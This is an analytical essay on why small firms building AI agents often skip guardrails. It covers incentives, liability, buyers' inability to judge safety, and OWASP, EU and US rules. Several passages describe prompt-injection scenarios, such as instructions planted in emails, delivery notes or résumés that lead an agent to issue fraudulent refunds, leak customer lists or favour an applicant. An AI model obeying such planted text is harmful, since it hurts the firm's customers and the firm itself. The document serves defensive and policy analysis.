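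The most common complaint was the engineering work. Each control adds code to an already complicated system, and somebody has to maintain that code as new attacks appear. Twelve developers said that protection made the agent less useful. One said, "The more you limit these tools, the less valued [it] is."

The 15 interviewees who described limited ownership often depended on parts that other teams had built. One found a vulnerability in another team's tool, learned that fixing it was not a priority for that team, and had to work around it. Another considered regulation the organization's concern, explaining, "I'm the tech guy."

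### Ability

In their bow-tie diagrams, the developers mapped controls much like those in the surveys and public code:

| Control | Developers, out of 35 |
|---|---|
| Fixing some actions, responses or output formats in advance | 15 |
| Checking actions and results, often with another model | 14 |
| Filtering the data that enters or leaves the agent | 11 |
| Limiting which data and tools the agent may access | 9 |
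| Narrowing the set of tools or what they can do | 8 |
| Having users approve or revise actions | 7 |

One team, for instance, never lets its agent combine a confidential sales database with Google Search, so that private data can't end up in a search query.

Seventeen developers worried that controls were themselves inconsistent, usually because they relied on a language model. One called such a control "another point of failure". This is a fair objection to a guard model, but not to code that compares two prices. A developer of a legal agent said there was almost no way to tell whether an answer was correct. Without known correct answers, a team can't measure whether a guardrail helps.

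Lee and colleagues argue that developers make agents safer by removing the freedom that makes them valuable. That is true of a general assistant, which people buy because it can do almost anything. It is much less true of the kettle firm's agent, because no customer benefits from letting the agent decide for itself how much money to refund.

### From IBM to a firm of five

IBM had an ethics board and software for AI governance at the time of the interviews, although the researchers didn't assess how well these covered agents. A small firm has neither, and probably has fewer corporate clients asking about security. It also has fewer customers to spread the cost over. A guardrail that costs $15,000 a year works out to 1.5 cents per user for a product with a million users, but $15 per customer for a firm with 1,000.

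One advantage of small firms is that arguments between teams are rare, because in a firm of five the person who writes the refund function can usually also change the agent's instructions. But the firm still depends on outside suppliers for the model and the payment service, and may assume those suppliers have handled safety.

In *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, Gao, Zahedi and colleagues (2025) found this assumption among developers who build on models trained by others. They interviewed 16 developers, five of them at small organizations, and surveyed another 86. Half of the interviewees relied partly on the companies that supplied their models or tools. One open-source developer said of Meta's models, "You don't really need to think too much about the ethical side".

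Seven of the 16 interviewees filter a model's input or output, and one of these, at a medium-sized organization, runs Llama Guard on the output. A question about filtering would have been useful in the larger survey. Gao and colleagues left it out because they kept their questionnaire short by asking only about practices that at least half of the interviewees had mentioned, and filtering was one person short of that threshold.

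The survey did cover obstacles, and its order is the reverse of the order in the interviews:

| Obstacle | Survey respondents who agreed | Interviewees who raised it, out of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Gaps in technical knowledge | 86% | 3 |
| Too few people | 83% | 5 |
| Unclear policies | 79% | 6 |
| Too little money and time | 74% | 6 |

The interview numbers are too small for their order to mean much. The survey percentages don't rank the obstacles reliably either, because a majority of respondents agreed with each of the 11. Even the least accepted, the trade-off between safety and performance, had 64% agreement. The survey shows that developers call a lack of knowledge an obstacle when asked about it, but not that it holds them back more than a lack of money.

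The evidence specific to small firms consists of a few remarks. One interviewee said, "since we are a small company, we don't have a big budget". Another worked in a small team that had only a verbal agreement to keep devices holding sensitive data in the office. Gao and colleagues contrast this team with a large company that requires encryption, but their table lists that company as small, so the contrast is weak evidence about the effect of company size.

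### Who bears the loss

Builders may also leave out a guardrail they understand because someone else would bear most of the harm. In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), Anderson, a security engineer at Cambridge, argues that poor incentives cause at least as much insecurity as poor technology. His best example is cash machine fraud. When a customer disputed a withdrawal, American banks had to prove the customer wrong, while in Britain, Norway and the Netherlands the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those three countries grew careless and eventually suffered epidemics of fraud, while American banks spent less on security and had much less fraud.

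Anderson also repeats the economist Hal Varian's observation that people might happily spend $100 on software to protect their own home computer, but would hardly spend $1 to stop attackers from using it against Amazon.

The kettle firm faces both kinds of risk. It pays for a fraudulent £1,000 refund itself, so it has a strong incentive to prevent one. If the agent emails the customer list to a stranger, most of the harm falls on the customers, who may receive convincing fake invoices for years and never learn where the sender got their addresses.

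A hypothetical example shows how large the gap can be. A small American software company sells a support agent to online shops. A guardrail would cost it $15,000 a year, mostly in staff time, and would cut the yearly chance of a serious data leak from 4% to 1%. A leak would cost the company $100,000 in lost business and repairs, and the shops and their customers $900,000.

| Expected loss per year | Without the guardrail | With it | Saving |
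|---|---|---|---|
| The builder | $4,000 | $1,000 | $3,000 |
| Everyone else | $36,000 | $9,000 | $27,000 |
| Total | $40,000 | $10,000 | $30,000 |

The guardrail costs the builder $15,000 and saves the builder only $3,000, although it saves everyone together $30,000. A builder who knows every figure in the table and cares only about profit will therefore leave it out.

The result depends heavily on the guardrail's price. If it cost less than $3,000 a year, the builder would want it out of self-interest alone. So this argument can explain why a firm skips a guardrail that takes weeks of engineering, but not why it skips a permission rule that takes an afternoon. Running costs are rarely an obstacle for a small firm either, since renting a guard model is cheap.

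### Buyers who cannot judge safety

The shops could in principle correct this by paying more for the safer agent, but they would need to know which agent is safer. If they don't, the market can fail. Anderson explains why with used cars, following Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970). Suppose a town has 100 good used cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones worth $1,000 each, and only the sellers know which are which. Buyers who expect an even chance of either will pay $2,000. No owner of a good car will sell at that price, so only bad cars are on offer. Once buyers notice, the price falls to $1,000.

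If the software company has 50 client shops, the guardrail adds $300 a year to what it must charge each one. A competitor without a guardrail can charge $300 less and still advertise "enterprise-grade guardrails" on its website. The shop owner has no easy way to compare the two products. Even researchers with tens of thousands of test samples disagree about which guard models are best, and a toolkit's protection depends on settings that the buyer never sees.

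A shop can reduce its risk by asking for a trial and testing the agent with fake attacks, or by asking for a contract that makes the builder pay for leaks. But a buyer who has never heard of prompt injection probably won't think to do either. Anderson adds that managers often choose a well-known supplier over a better product because nobody gets fired for it. So a small builder with a good guardrail is at a disadvantage on both price and reputation.

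The argument applies less to the kettle firm itself, because its customers are choosing a kettle and would probably ignore the support agent's security even if they could judge it.

Anderson also calls it rational to ship early and fix security later in markets where a product gains value as more people use it, because the first supplier to grow can lock out the rest. A startup that hopes to become the standard platform for shop agents may reason this way, and nine of the IBM developers mentioned time pressure. But a kettle shop doesn't gain this advantage by launching its agent a month early.

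### Firms too small to pay for the harm

A law could make the builder pay the other $900,000, but this works only if the builder has the money. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) shows that a party with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 the same as one of $30,000, because it can't lose more than it has.

In his model, a party chooses how much to spend on care, $x$, and the chance of an accident, $p(x)$, falls as it spends more. If the harm is $\ell$, the best level of care for society has the lowest total of

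$$x + p(x)\,\ell$$

A party with assets $y$ smaller than $\ell$, which is liable for all the harm it causes and isn't especially afraid of risk, minimizes a different total:

$$x + p(x)\,y$$

Because $y$ is smaller, each dollar of care appears to save the party less, so it spends too little on care, or nothing if it has very few assets.

In the hypothetical, the guardrail removes three percentage points of risk, so it pays for itself only if the builder stands to lose at least

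$$\frac{\$15{,}000}{0.03} = \$500{,}000$$

Under such a law, a company worth $2 million would install the guardrail, but one worth $200,000 would still leave it out because it would save only $6,000 a year in expected losses.

The threshold is somewhat lower under a negligence rule, where a firm that has taken proper care owes nothing for harm to others. Suppose a court would count this guardrail as proper care. A builder who installs it pays $15,000 and still has a 1% chance of its own $100,000 loss, for an expected cost of $16,000. Without the guardrail, it has a 4% chance of losing everything, which is a larger expected loss if the company is worth more than $400,000. Shavell finds more generally that negligence rules give a stronger incentive to take care, because care removes the liability instead of just making it less likely.

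Insurance only partly solves this problem. If the party with $30,000 buys full cover for $100,000, seven tenths of its premium pays for losses it would never have borne, so it may sensibly buy little or none. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, adds that compulsory insurance tends to make people more careful when insurers can observe their care, but less careful when insurers can't. An insurer could easily check whether a builder has installed a guardrail toolkit, but would have more trouble checking whether the builder has configured it properly.

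These models describe individuals, but Shavell expects many of the conclusions to hold for firms. However, a founder who has put ten years of work into a small company may dread losing it far more than losing the money it holds, and would then take more care than the formula predicts. IBM can't serve as a test of any of this, because it could easily pay a $1 million claim.

### When leaving a guardrail out is reasonable

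The same arithmetic can justify installing nothing. If a leak would cost everyone combined less than $500,000, the $15,000 guardrail costs more than it can be expected to save, even counting losses outside the firm. Many tools put far less than that at risk. An agent that searches a public manual and drafts answers for an employee to edit can embarrass the firm, but it has no payment function or customer records to misuse.

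Better models also leave less risk for a guardrail to remove. Suppose a newer model cuts the yearly risk from 4% to 0.5%, and the guardrail still removes three quarters of what remains. The guardrail would then save everyone combined $3,750 a year, a quarter of its cost. One IBM team reasoned this way and worried less about made-up tool calls after moving to larger models. Some recent models resist known attacks without a guardrail, but even a capable model can break written rules when nobody is attacking it, as GPT-5 did in Hong and colleagues' tests.

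Builders have the strongest case for leaving out a guardrail when permissions already limit the damage an agent can do. If the builder stores the customer list where the agent can't read it, and the worst possible leak falls from $1 million to $100,000, the guardrail saves $3,000 a year in total. The permission may have taken a day to set up, and it doesn't misclassify emails. A team that chooses this over a guard model is probably right, although it would be counted as unprotected in a survey that covered only guard models.

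False alarms also reduce the value of a guardrail. The one in the example produces a net gain of $15,000 a year, but that gain would disappear if it also wrongly stopped 600 customers and each lost $25 worth of time.

These reasons can justify leaving out guardrails only if the builder has considered what the agent can access and what harm a mistake could do. The code may look the same whether or not the builder has considered this.

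### Lack of expertise or lack of incentive

Information would help a builder who doesn't know that a delivery note can carry an attack, but one who knows and has calculated that the customers will bear the loss needs a reason to care about them. Existing interviews don't distinguish these cases very well, because the most common complaint, engineering cost, fits both. An experienced engineer might add a check in a day that takes a beginner two weeks, so lack of skill makes protection more expensive.

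Incentives also affect how much people learn. The American banks in Anderson's example spent less on security but more effectively, presumably because they had a reason to find out what worked. Banks in different countries may also have differed in other ways, but the comparison suggests that people sometimes lack expertise because they have little incentive to acquire it.

A randomized experiment could show whether builders leave guardrails out because they lack knowledge or because of the cost. Researchers would recruit a few hundred small builders who have agents in use. One group would get a short practical guide, a second a payment that covers the cost of a guardrail, a third both, and a fourth nothing. Six months later, the researchers would attack each agent, with the builder's permission, instead of asking what the builder had installed. If the guide alone made a large difference,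 lack of knowledge was a major cause. If only the payment did, the builders had already known enough. Free installation would be a poor substitute for the guide because it both supplies expertise and removes the cost. With about 100 builders in each group, the experiment would usually detect a rise in the share of protected agents from 10% to 25%.

A cheaper study would check whether the same firm limits both the refunds its agent can issue and what the agent can do with the customer list. The same staff make both decisions, so their general expertise is constant, but the firm bears the loss from bad refunds while its customers bear most of the loss from a misused list. If small firms often limit refunds but leave the list exposed, incentives are the more likely cause, provided that the two checks are about equally hard to build. If they leave both exposed, ignorance seems more likely, because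 they are failing to protect their own money too.

Researchers could also tell builders about a gap and record how long they take to close it. A firm that fixes its refund function the next morning probably hadn't known about the problem. If a firm's customer list is still exposed a year after a clear warning, and the fix is simple, lack of expertise is unlikely to be the reason.

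## Security checklists and laws that push builders to add guardrails

A builder has little financial reason to prevent a leak if customers would bear most of the harm. Checklists, large buyers and laws can supply a reason if they reach the builder and require measures that work, and if someone checks compliance. The table includes guidance on generative AI from NIST, the US standards institute, and ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how organizations manage AI.

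| Rule | Whom it reaches | What it requires | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP's Top 10 lists | Anyone who chooses to use them | Nothing, but they recommend several protections, including filters | Nobody, unless a buyer or auditor asks |
| NIST's generative AI profile | Anyone who chooses to use it | Nothing, but it suggests about 200 actions, including filters | Nobody, unless a buyer or auditor asks |
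| ISO/IEC 42001 | Organizations that want a certificate | A process for finding and treating risks | A certification company |
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Mainly suppliers of AI for listed uses, such as hiring | Results, such as suitable resistance to attack | Usually the supplier, then national authorities |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Makers of software products sold in the EU | Secure design and security updates | Usually the maker, then national authorities |
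| California SB 243 | Operators of companion chatbots, whatever their size | A protocol against suicide and self-harm content | Injured users, through the courts |
| Illinois SB 315 | Developers with over $500 million in revenue | Audits | Auditors |

No row of this table obliges the five-person kettle firm to put a check on its refund function.

### OWASP's advice on prompt injection

OWASP (2024) dates its first list of risks for language model applications to August 2023 and the second edition to November 2024. A third followed in August 2026, and prompt injection comes first in all of them. In the second edition, OWASP recommends seven measures against it:

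| Measure | At the kettle firm | Can a guardrail toolkit supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict the model through its instructions | Tell the agent to handle only orders and refunds | No, the builder writes them |
| Set an output format and check it with fixed code | Reject a refund call that has no order number | Yes |
| Filter inputs and outputs | Scan emails and delivery notes for planted instructions | Yes |
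| Limit privileges | Use a payment credential that can only refund the original card | No, the builder sets this up with the payment service |
| Require approval for high-risk actions | Have a person approve refunds above £100 | Partly, since some frameworks can pause an agent |
| Separate and label outside content | Mark the email and the delivery note as untrusted | Partly, but the builder's code assembles the prompt |
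| Attack the system in tests | Plant a false refund instruction in a test order | No, this is work on the finished agent |

A builder who only installs Prompt Guard has implemented part of one measure. Limiting privileges does far more to prevent the £1,000 refund, and OWASP advises builders to keep sensitive functions in the application's own code rather than give them to the model.

OWASP doubts that any foolproof way to prevent prompt injection exists. The third edition of its LLM Top 10 says that no reliable prevention exists today and that input filters get worse as attackers adapt, according to *OWASP LLM Top 10 (2026)*, a guide from the security training company HackerDNA. Red Hat's *Beyond guardrails* adds that the same tricks may work on a guard model. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that OWASP therefore advises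 builders to assume that injections will eventually succeed, and to limit what the model may do and where its output may go.

Builders can apply this advice using a test that OWASP takes from Simon Willison. An agent is in danger if it can read private data, process text from outsiders, and send information out. Removing any one of these abilities prevents the worst leaks. The kettle firm's agent has all three and has to read emails, but the firm can limit the order lookup to the verified sender's own orders and send replies only to the address on the order. A planted instruction could then do little more than show a customer her own data. The test only covers stolen data, though, and an agent could pay out £1,000 without access to any private data.

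A different entry, Excessive Agency, fits the refund better. It rose from sixth place to third in 2026, and it covers agents with tools they don't need, overly broad permissions, or too much freedom to act without approval. Respan (2026), which sells attack tests for agents, says the remedy is to keep credentials in trusted code and have a fixed policy engine recheck every sensitive call just before it runs. The price check in the kettle firm's refund function is a small version of this.

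OWASP (2025) released a separate Top 10 for agents in December 2025. It advises builders to read both lists if their model can use tools. For a five-person firm, that means reading twenty entries, many of them about things it may never work with, such as training data and vector databases.

### Votes, incidents and the ranking

OWASP used to rank the risks in its LLM Top 10 by a vote among practitioners. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), OWASP also collected 7,714 real incidents for the third edition, 6,639 of them detailed enough to classify, and gave them a quarter of the weight in the ranking. Prompt injection came first in the vote but would have missed the top ten on incidents alone. Misinformation ranked near the bottom in the vote but near the top in the incident data.

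OWASP says the count for injections is low because teams defend hard against them, so few successful attacks reach a public database. That may well be true of companies with security departments, but the count would also be low if few attackers had tried or if the victims hadn't noticed. OWASP's explanation also fits poorly with the open-source agents that Dai and colleagues examined, since very few of them had tests for such attacks. The first-place ranking of injections is not an estimate of how often they happen. At a shop, wrong answers about the refund policy are probably more frequent.

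Security companies also have a commercial interest in the list. When OWASP (2026) promoted the new edition in September, it announced four new sponsors, and several of the companies it quoted in support sell protection for agents. This doesn't show that sponsors influenced the ranking, and outsiders can partly check the vote against the incident data.

### Coverage in advertisements

Vendors can easily turn a checklist's numbered entries into advertising. SafePrompt, a service that scans prompts, claims to cover "All primary mitigations" for prompt injection with a single call before the model runs, after less than 20 minutes of set-up. That call can't limit what the payment credential allows, ask a person to approve a refund, or test the finished agent. It mostly covers the input half of one of OWASP's seven measures. SafePrompt bases its claim partly on redescribing the measures as input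 validation, "privilege-aware prompt design" and monitoring, but mentioning privileges in a prompt is a much weaker protection than removing them.

Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications 2026 Is Here* matches Prisma AIRS to at least five entries on the agents list, including tool misuse and goal hijacking. Microsoft claims its Agent Governance Toolkit covers all ten, although its own limitations page undercuts that claim for indirect injections. A buyer can learn from these matches that a product has some feature aimed at a risk, but not what share of attacks the feature stops or how much harmless work it blocks.

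A tool can earn a tick on a coverage chart without working well or being well tested. ProtectAI's detector would earn one for prompt injection, although GPT-4o could not finish any task in AgentDyn with the detector in place. Even for Agent Memory Guard, OWASP's reference tool for the memory poisoning entry, there is little evidence beyond the small test that Help Net Security reported.

Suppose the kettle firm has to choose between a product that covers all ten entries and catches 30% of attacks, and a refund function that caps refunds at the price paid. A coverage chart would show ten entries for the product and one for the refund function, which addresses only part of that entry. But with 20 attacks a month, the product lets 14 through, while no attack can make the refund function exceed its cap.

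Coverage claims also need to name the edition, because LLM06 meant Excessive Agency in the second edition and means Unbounded Consumption, or runaway computing costs, in the third. A firm that says it has "addressed LLM06" could mean either. Respan recommends recording the edition next to each result and marking untested entries as untested instead of counting them as passes. Respan sells such tests, but the advice is sound. For example, a tester who can only chat with an agent can't tell whether somebody tampered with its model files, so that risk shouldn't count as a pass.

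### Standards and buyers' questionnaires

NIST's generative AI profile, published in July 2024, is voluntary. It describes twelve risks and suggests about 200 actions. One action closely resembles a guardrail, since it calls for filtering harmful or illegal content with fixed rules or additional models that flag inputs and outputs. Most of the others concern governance, testing, documentation and monitoring, and a small firm could spend weeks deciding which apply.

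ISO/IEC 42001 differs in that organizations can be certified against it. The organization assesses its AI risks, chooses controls, and explains why it left out any of the standard's listed controls. An outside auditor then checks that the organization has this process and follows it. A company could pass with a guard model, with narrow permissions, or with a documented decision that its agent is harmless enough to need neither. The certificate is evidence that someone considered the risk, but it gives little evidence of whether a planted delivery note would fool the agent.

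These documents affect small sellers mainly through their customers. A guardrail would cost the software company from the last section $15,000 a year and save it only $3,000. But if three large retailers, each worth $5,000 a year in profit, refuse to buy the agent without a guardrail, installing one also protects $15,000 of profit. The total benefit is then $18,000 a year, which exceeds the cost, so the company installs it.

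This depends on the buyers being able to tell. If they only ask whether the company has guardrails, it can install a free filter in an afternoon, leave it on a setting that logs failures without blocking anything, answer yes, and keep both the contracts and the $15,000. Better questions make this harder:

| Weak question | What can hide behind a "yes" | Better question |
|---|---|---|
| Do you protect against prompt injection? | Any filter, however poor | If an injection succeeds, what can the agent do, and what code limits it? |
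| Do you follow the OWASP Top 10? | An old edition, or a coverage chart | Which 2026 entries have you tested on this agent, and which have you not? |
| Do you use guardrails? | A check that only writes to a log | What happens to a payment when the check fails or doesn't respond? |
| Is your guard model accurate? | The vendor's own benchmark | How many harmless messages did it block last month? |

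A buyer still needs someone who can understand the answers to a questionnaire. Banks and large retailers employ such people, but the fifty shops that are the company's usual customers probably don't. Small sellers to small buyers may therefore never receive a questionnaire.

According to Respan, auditors and corporate buyers treat OWASP's material as a baseline even though it has no legal force. That is plausible, but Respan gives no figures for how often it happens. Invicti notes that an appendix in the third edition matches the ten risks to nine other frameworks, including NIST's profile, so a seller can reuse the same work for several questionnaires. Practitioners need this kind of help, since Lee and colleagues point to earlier research in which AI practitioners were confused about which frameworks applied to them and had trouble fitting them into daily work.

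### European law

The EU's AI Act assigns duties by role. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and supplies it or puts it into use under its own name. A deployer uses a system in its work. If a software company sells a support agent to shops, the company is a provider and the shops are deployers. The kettle firm is both, because it built the agent it uses. The Act may apply to the firm even though it is British, because it also covers foreign firms when somebody uses their system's output in the EU. A customer in France who gets a reply from the agent might count.

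The Act's heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems, meaning AI for listed uses such as hiring, education and credit, and AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The firm's kettle-refund agent is not on the list, so the firm's main duty under the Act is to make sure customers know they are dealing with AI, unless that is obvious. Telling customers this does not prevent the agent from emailing a customer's address to a stranger.

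Under the EU AI Act, software that ranks job applicants is high-risk. It must have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, with measures, where appropriate, against inputs designed to make the model err. In one of OWASP's examples of prompt injection, an applicant splits a malicious prompt across a résumé so that the model recommends him regardless of his experience. A small company selling such software could strip out hidden text, run a guard model, or have a person read every résumé, because the Act leaves the method to the provider. For most of the high-risk uses the Act lists, the provider assesses its own compliance before selling the system, and national authorities may check later.

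Builders have longer to prepare than they expected. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed the duties for listed uses from August 2026 to December 2, 2027, and those for AI in regulated products to August 2, 2028. For now, the only way to measure how these duties affect guardrail use is to ask firms what they are preparing.

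Fines may be a weak incentive for small providers. The maximum for breaking the high-risk duties is €15 million or 3% of yearly worldwide turnover. A large company faces whichever is higher, a small one whichever is lower. With a turnover of €1 million, the most that the company can owe is

$$0.03 \times €1{,}000{,}000 = €30{,}000$$

If a company sees a one-in-ten chance of the full €30,000 fine, the expected cost is €3,000, far too little to justify a guardrail at €15,000 a year. Authorities can also order a system off the market, which is a much more serious threat to a company with one product.

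The Omnibus also bans AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material from December 2, 2026. Builders of image and video tools have the most to do to comply. A general photo editor would need a filter if the ban covers tools without reasonable protection, but not if it covers only tools made to produce such material. Anyone who offers image editing would need to check the wording to know which applies.

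The filter has to check pictures as well as text. "Take off the coat" is a harmless request if the photo shows a coat rack, but only the uploaded photo or the result can show that. Llama Guard 4 is a poor fit for checking the result because it doesn't support AI-generated images.

The Cyber Resilience Act requires makers of software products sold in the EU to assess the products' security risks, ship them with secure default settings, and provide security updates, normally for at least five years. Most of these duties start on December 11, 2027. Since September 11, 2026, makers have also had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting, with a first warning within 24 hours, although small firms can't be fined for missing the 24-hour deadline. The law defines a vulnerability broadly, as a weakness that a cyber threat can exploit. This would plausibly include a weakness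 that lets an agent follow instructions on a web page and hand over a customer list.

A company that sells shops a plugin containing its agent would probably fall under this law. A purely hosted service usually doesn't, and the kettle firm probably wouldn't either, because it sells no software. As with the AI Act, the maker decides how to reach the required level of security, and most makers assess their own compliance. The law also requires care in choosing components, including open-source ones such as guardrail toolkits. A maker who had installed the malicious release of Guardrails AI in May 2026 would have made its product less secure.

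Older data protection laws may matter more to the kettle firm than either of these. In both the EU and the UK, firms of any size must give personal data security appropriate to the risk, whatever software handles it. These laws don't mention guardrails. They cover the firm's customer list, but not a £1,000 refund that the firm pays with its own money.

### California and Illinois

California's SB 243, in force since January 1, 2026, comes closest to requiring a guardrail. It applies to operators of companion chatbots, systems that can meet a person's social needs and keep up a relationship over many conversations. An operator may not let its chatbot talk to users without maintaining a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, which must include referring users at risk to a crisis service. The operator must also publish details of the protocol and take reasonable measures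 against sexually explicit images for users it knows to be minors.

The law has no revenue threshold, so it applies even to two people who build a companion app on a rented model. It exempts customer service bots and therefore does not cover the kettle firm. To maintain such a protocol, an operator would probably need some way to recognize messages about self-harm. The operator could run a classifier on every message, write instructions into the prompt, or do both.

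Suppose an app has 50,000 conversations a month and 100 of them involve a user at risk. With a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%, a classifier recognizes 90 of these users and wrongly flags 499 others:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{90}{90 + 499} \approx 15\%$$

A precision of 15% would be a nuisance at the kettle firm's support desk. Here, most false alarms only show someone a crisis line number, so the operator should probably lower the threshold and accept more of them. But if the protocol ended the conversation at every flag, it would harm lonely people who had only mentioned a sad film.

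No official tests the classifier before launch, so enforcement mostly comes afterwards. Someone injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, and from July 2027 operators must report yearly to the state's suicide prevention office. A very small operator might have too little money to pay a large award, the weakness in liability that Shavell described.

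The audits in Illinois's SB 315 cover only developers with over $500 million in revenue, which excludes the two people with the companion app and nearly all the other builders discussed here. These builders could benefit indirectly if audits make the underlying models harder to misuse. But an audit of the company that trained a model can't reveal that a kettle shop, for example, gave its agent an unlimited payment credential.

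The revenue threshold makes sense for audits, which cost a small company about as much as a medium-sized one. A $50,000 audit takes 5% of $1 million in revenue but 0.01% of $500 million. The threshold makes less sense for requirements that cost little to meet, such as limiting how much an agent can pay out.

### Evidence that rules change practice

None of the surveys, interviews or code studies in the earlier sections measured guardrail use before and after a rule took effect. Of the 35 IBM developers, 11 gave compliance as a reason to rank a risk higher. This shows that rules can get developers' attention at a company with lawyers and an ethics board, but not whether the 11 then installed anything or whether a five-person firm would have heard of the rule. Cleanlab's finding that more regulated firms planned to add approvals has the same limits and comes from a smaller sample.

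OWASP's list offers a rough test of how much advice alone changes what builders do. Dai and colleagues found attack tests for prompt injection in only 5% of popular open-source agents, though the list had recommended such tests for well over a year and had ranked prompt injection first for almost three. The figure might have been lower without the list. Approvals and sandboxes were far more common, but developers have reasons besides OWASP's advice to add those, such as preventing the loss of users' files. OWASP announced that people downloaded the third edition 10,000 times in 48 hours, which shows interest but is little evidence that builders followed the advice.

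Older security rules have a longer record than those for AI guardrails. Card companies require online shops to meet a standard called PCI DSS, and many shops rely on approved scanning companies to show that they do. In *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry* (2019), Rahaman, Wang and Yao built a test shop with 35 known weaknesses and had six scanners examine it. None fully followed the official scanning guidelines, and shops could get certificates with serious weaknesses still in place. The researchers then scanned 1,203 real shopping sites and found that 86% had at least one violation that should have disqualified them. The standard may still have improved these sites, since nobody knows how secure they would have been without it. But mandatory guardrail certificates could have similar problems if certifiers compete for customers on price and convenience.

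A badge can attract untrustworthy sellers. In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (2009), Edelman compared websites with and without privacy seals. Sites with a seal from TRUSTe, which did little checking, were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without one, presumably because dubious sites had the most to gain from a badge. A competing seal with somewhat stricter requirements had a small positive value. An "OWASP-aligned" badge that any vendor can award itself looks much more like TRUSTe's seal.

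Rules can also work without naming any product. American states passed laws at different times that require firms to tell people when their data has leaked. Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti compared the states in *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (2011) and estimated that the laws cut identity theft from such breaches by about 6%. The effect is modest, and part of it may come from victims protecting themselves after a warning. Still, the laws gave firms a reason to avoid leaks and let them choose how, while no one has shown that a guardrail checklist measurably reduces harm.

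Researchers could use SB 243 to do the same for guardrails. They could send an identical set of messages about self-harm to companion apps of different sizes and record which ones refer the user to a crisis service. They could repeat the test every few months, and run it elsewhere before similar laws take effect there. This would measure the behavior the law is meant to change better than counting published protocols, which would mostly show whether operators can write one.

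### Whether laws should bind small builders

One argument for applying these laws to small firms is that a firm's size doesn't limit the harm it can cause. A five-person firm can run an agent with access to a million customer records. Self-interest, competition and liability may give such a firm too little reason to protect those customers. A duty to protect them before any harm occurs at least doesn't depend on what the firm can pay afterward. Exempting small firms would also let them undercut larger competitors by skipping protection.

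However, the fixed costs of compliance burden small firms most, and many small agents can do almost no harm. Regulators couldn't inspect every agent, so most builders would fill in a form, and honest builders would spend the most time on it. The worst version of such a law would require builders to install "a guardrail." They could comply by adding a filter that misses most attacks, but would break the law if they sensibly removed the agent's access to the customer list instead. The requirement would also favor established vendors, whose products already come with a coverage chart.

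Most of these objections apply to a duty tied to a product or a certificate, and much less to a short duty that depends on what the agent can do. Such a duty could require a builder whose agent moves money or reads other people's personal data to limit those powers in code, keep a log, and run a few attack tests before launch. That would take the kettle firm a few days at most, and a builder whose agent only searches a public manual would have to do nothing. The duty would still be hard to enforce against a firm that nobody has heard of. After a leak, though, a court or regulator could ask for the code and the test results, and a firm that had neither would struggle to argue that it had taken care.

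The platforms that small builders use could also take on some of the burden. Many now offer guardrails as optional modules. If a platform had to ship agents with narrow permissions and payment approval on by default, its engineers would protect thousands of shops whose owners have never heard of OWASP. Builders could still turn these protections off, and some would the first time a refund was delayed, but they would have to make that choice deliberately. Such a rule would not cover the kettle firm, which wrote its own agent.
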